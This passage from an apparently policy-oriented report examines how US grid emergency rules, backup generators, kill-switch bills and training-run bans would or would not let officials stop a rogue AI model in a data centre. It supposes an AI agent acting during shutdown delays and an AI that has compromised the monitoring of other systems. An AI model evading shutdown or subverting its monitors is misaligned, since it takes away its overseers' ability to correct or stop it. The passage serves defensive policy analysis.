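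The same-day approval shows that the federal government can issue an electricity order quickly, but carrying it out takes longer. Under PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), PJM contacts the companies that own the transmission lines, which work with local electricity suppliers, and the suppliers then contact the data centres. The transmission companies asked for these messages to go through each customer's usual account representative. A later draft of PJM's emergency manual sets a target of having large sites on backup power within 15 minutes of the instruction. That may be quick enough to prevent a blackout, but an AI agent could do a great deal in that time, and its servers would then keep running on backup power.

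The legal basis for these orders, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the energy secretary require companies to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity in an emergency. In May 2025 the Energy Department used it to keep a Michigan power plant open past its planned retirement, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*. The government would have to read the law very broadly to forbid a data centre from using its own generators.

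#### PJM's proposal for new data centres

In August 2026 PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, to approve an additional emergency step. It would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect after 1 June 2027 and have not brought enough new generating capacity to cover their demand. When supplies ran low, PJM would tell utilities to reduce these sites' use before reducing that of existing customers. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) says that sites with backup generators could switch to them. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (2026) reports that a data centre could also receive payment under the plan for reducing its demand.

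PJM has no authority to curtail the sites' power and would need the cooperation of state governments to impose the cuts, according to Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*, which carries a Reuters report. If the country's largest grid operator cannot order a data centre off the grid to prevent a blackout, it can hardly do so because of what a model is doing.

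| Measure | Who acts | What the data centre does | A model on a site with full backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 6 during a firm load shed | ERCOT and the local utility | Takes less power from the grid | Keeps running |
| Federal orders of January and May 2026 | PJM, through utilities | Runs its own generators | Keeps running |
| PJM's August 2026 proposal | PJM and utilities, with state cooperation | Uses less power or switches to generators | Keeps running |
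| Emergency power-off switch | Staff on site | Loses grid and backup power | Stops |

The grid rules could still help with a shutdown by recording which sites have backup power. PJM proposes to keep a register of large electricity users, with their size, location, backup generators and fuel. Texas requires large sites to disclose their backup generators to the utility, which passes the information to ERCOT, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of SB 6. An official who knew which site to close could use such records to find out which generators would also have to be switched off. But the records describe electricity customers, not the models running on site, and the entry for a colocation site might name only the landlord.

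### Proposals for a direct power to stop AI

The Hugging Face incident led to a bill within days. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), describes the bill as an attempt to make technology companies build kill switches into their AI systems, and regards the switch itself as the danger. NVIDIA objects to off switches in its chips for a similar reason. In both cases, much of the risk depends on who holds the switch and how orders are authenticated.

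OpenAI is working to speed up the early steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI system monitoring the reasoning of others. Automation would save the time people spend deciding. It would be least useful against the Brown report's main concern, an AI system that has already compromised the monitoring, so an operator would still want a shutdown method that doesn't depend on that monitoring.

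In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a different kind of power, under which the government could block training it considered too risky. He also wants compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Blocking a training run is easier than stopping a model in use. The largest runs last for weeks or months and need huge clusters, so there are few sites to watch, and no customers lose a service when a run stops. If a lab defied the order, its cloud company could disable the links between the accelerators, as Oracle probably could at Abilene. But a training ban would not stop the adapted model in the colocation scenario, because its developer finished training it long before the trouble began.

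Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026. The term means that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself, often through rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic can pay for assessments and outside testing more easily than a start-up can. But a power to block the riskiest training would mostly restrict the few companies that train the strongest models, including Anthropic. The objection therefore applies more to the assessment and testing requirements than to the power to stop a training run.

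Neither side of that dispute addresses the Brown report's main criticism of current proposals, that they focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. A government that had Amodei's new power could send an order to a lab's head office. If the lab refused, officials would still need someone at the cloud company who could remove the job, or someone at the building who knew which breakers to open and how to keep the generators from starting. No US law requires the cloud company or the building's operator to have such a person on duty.
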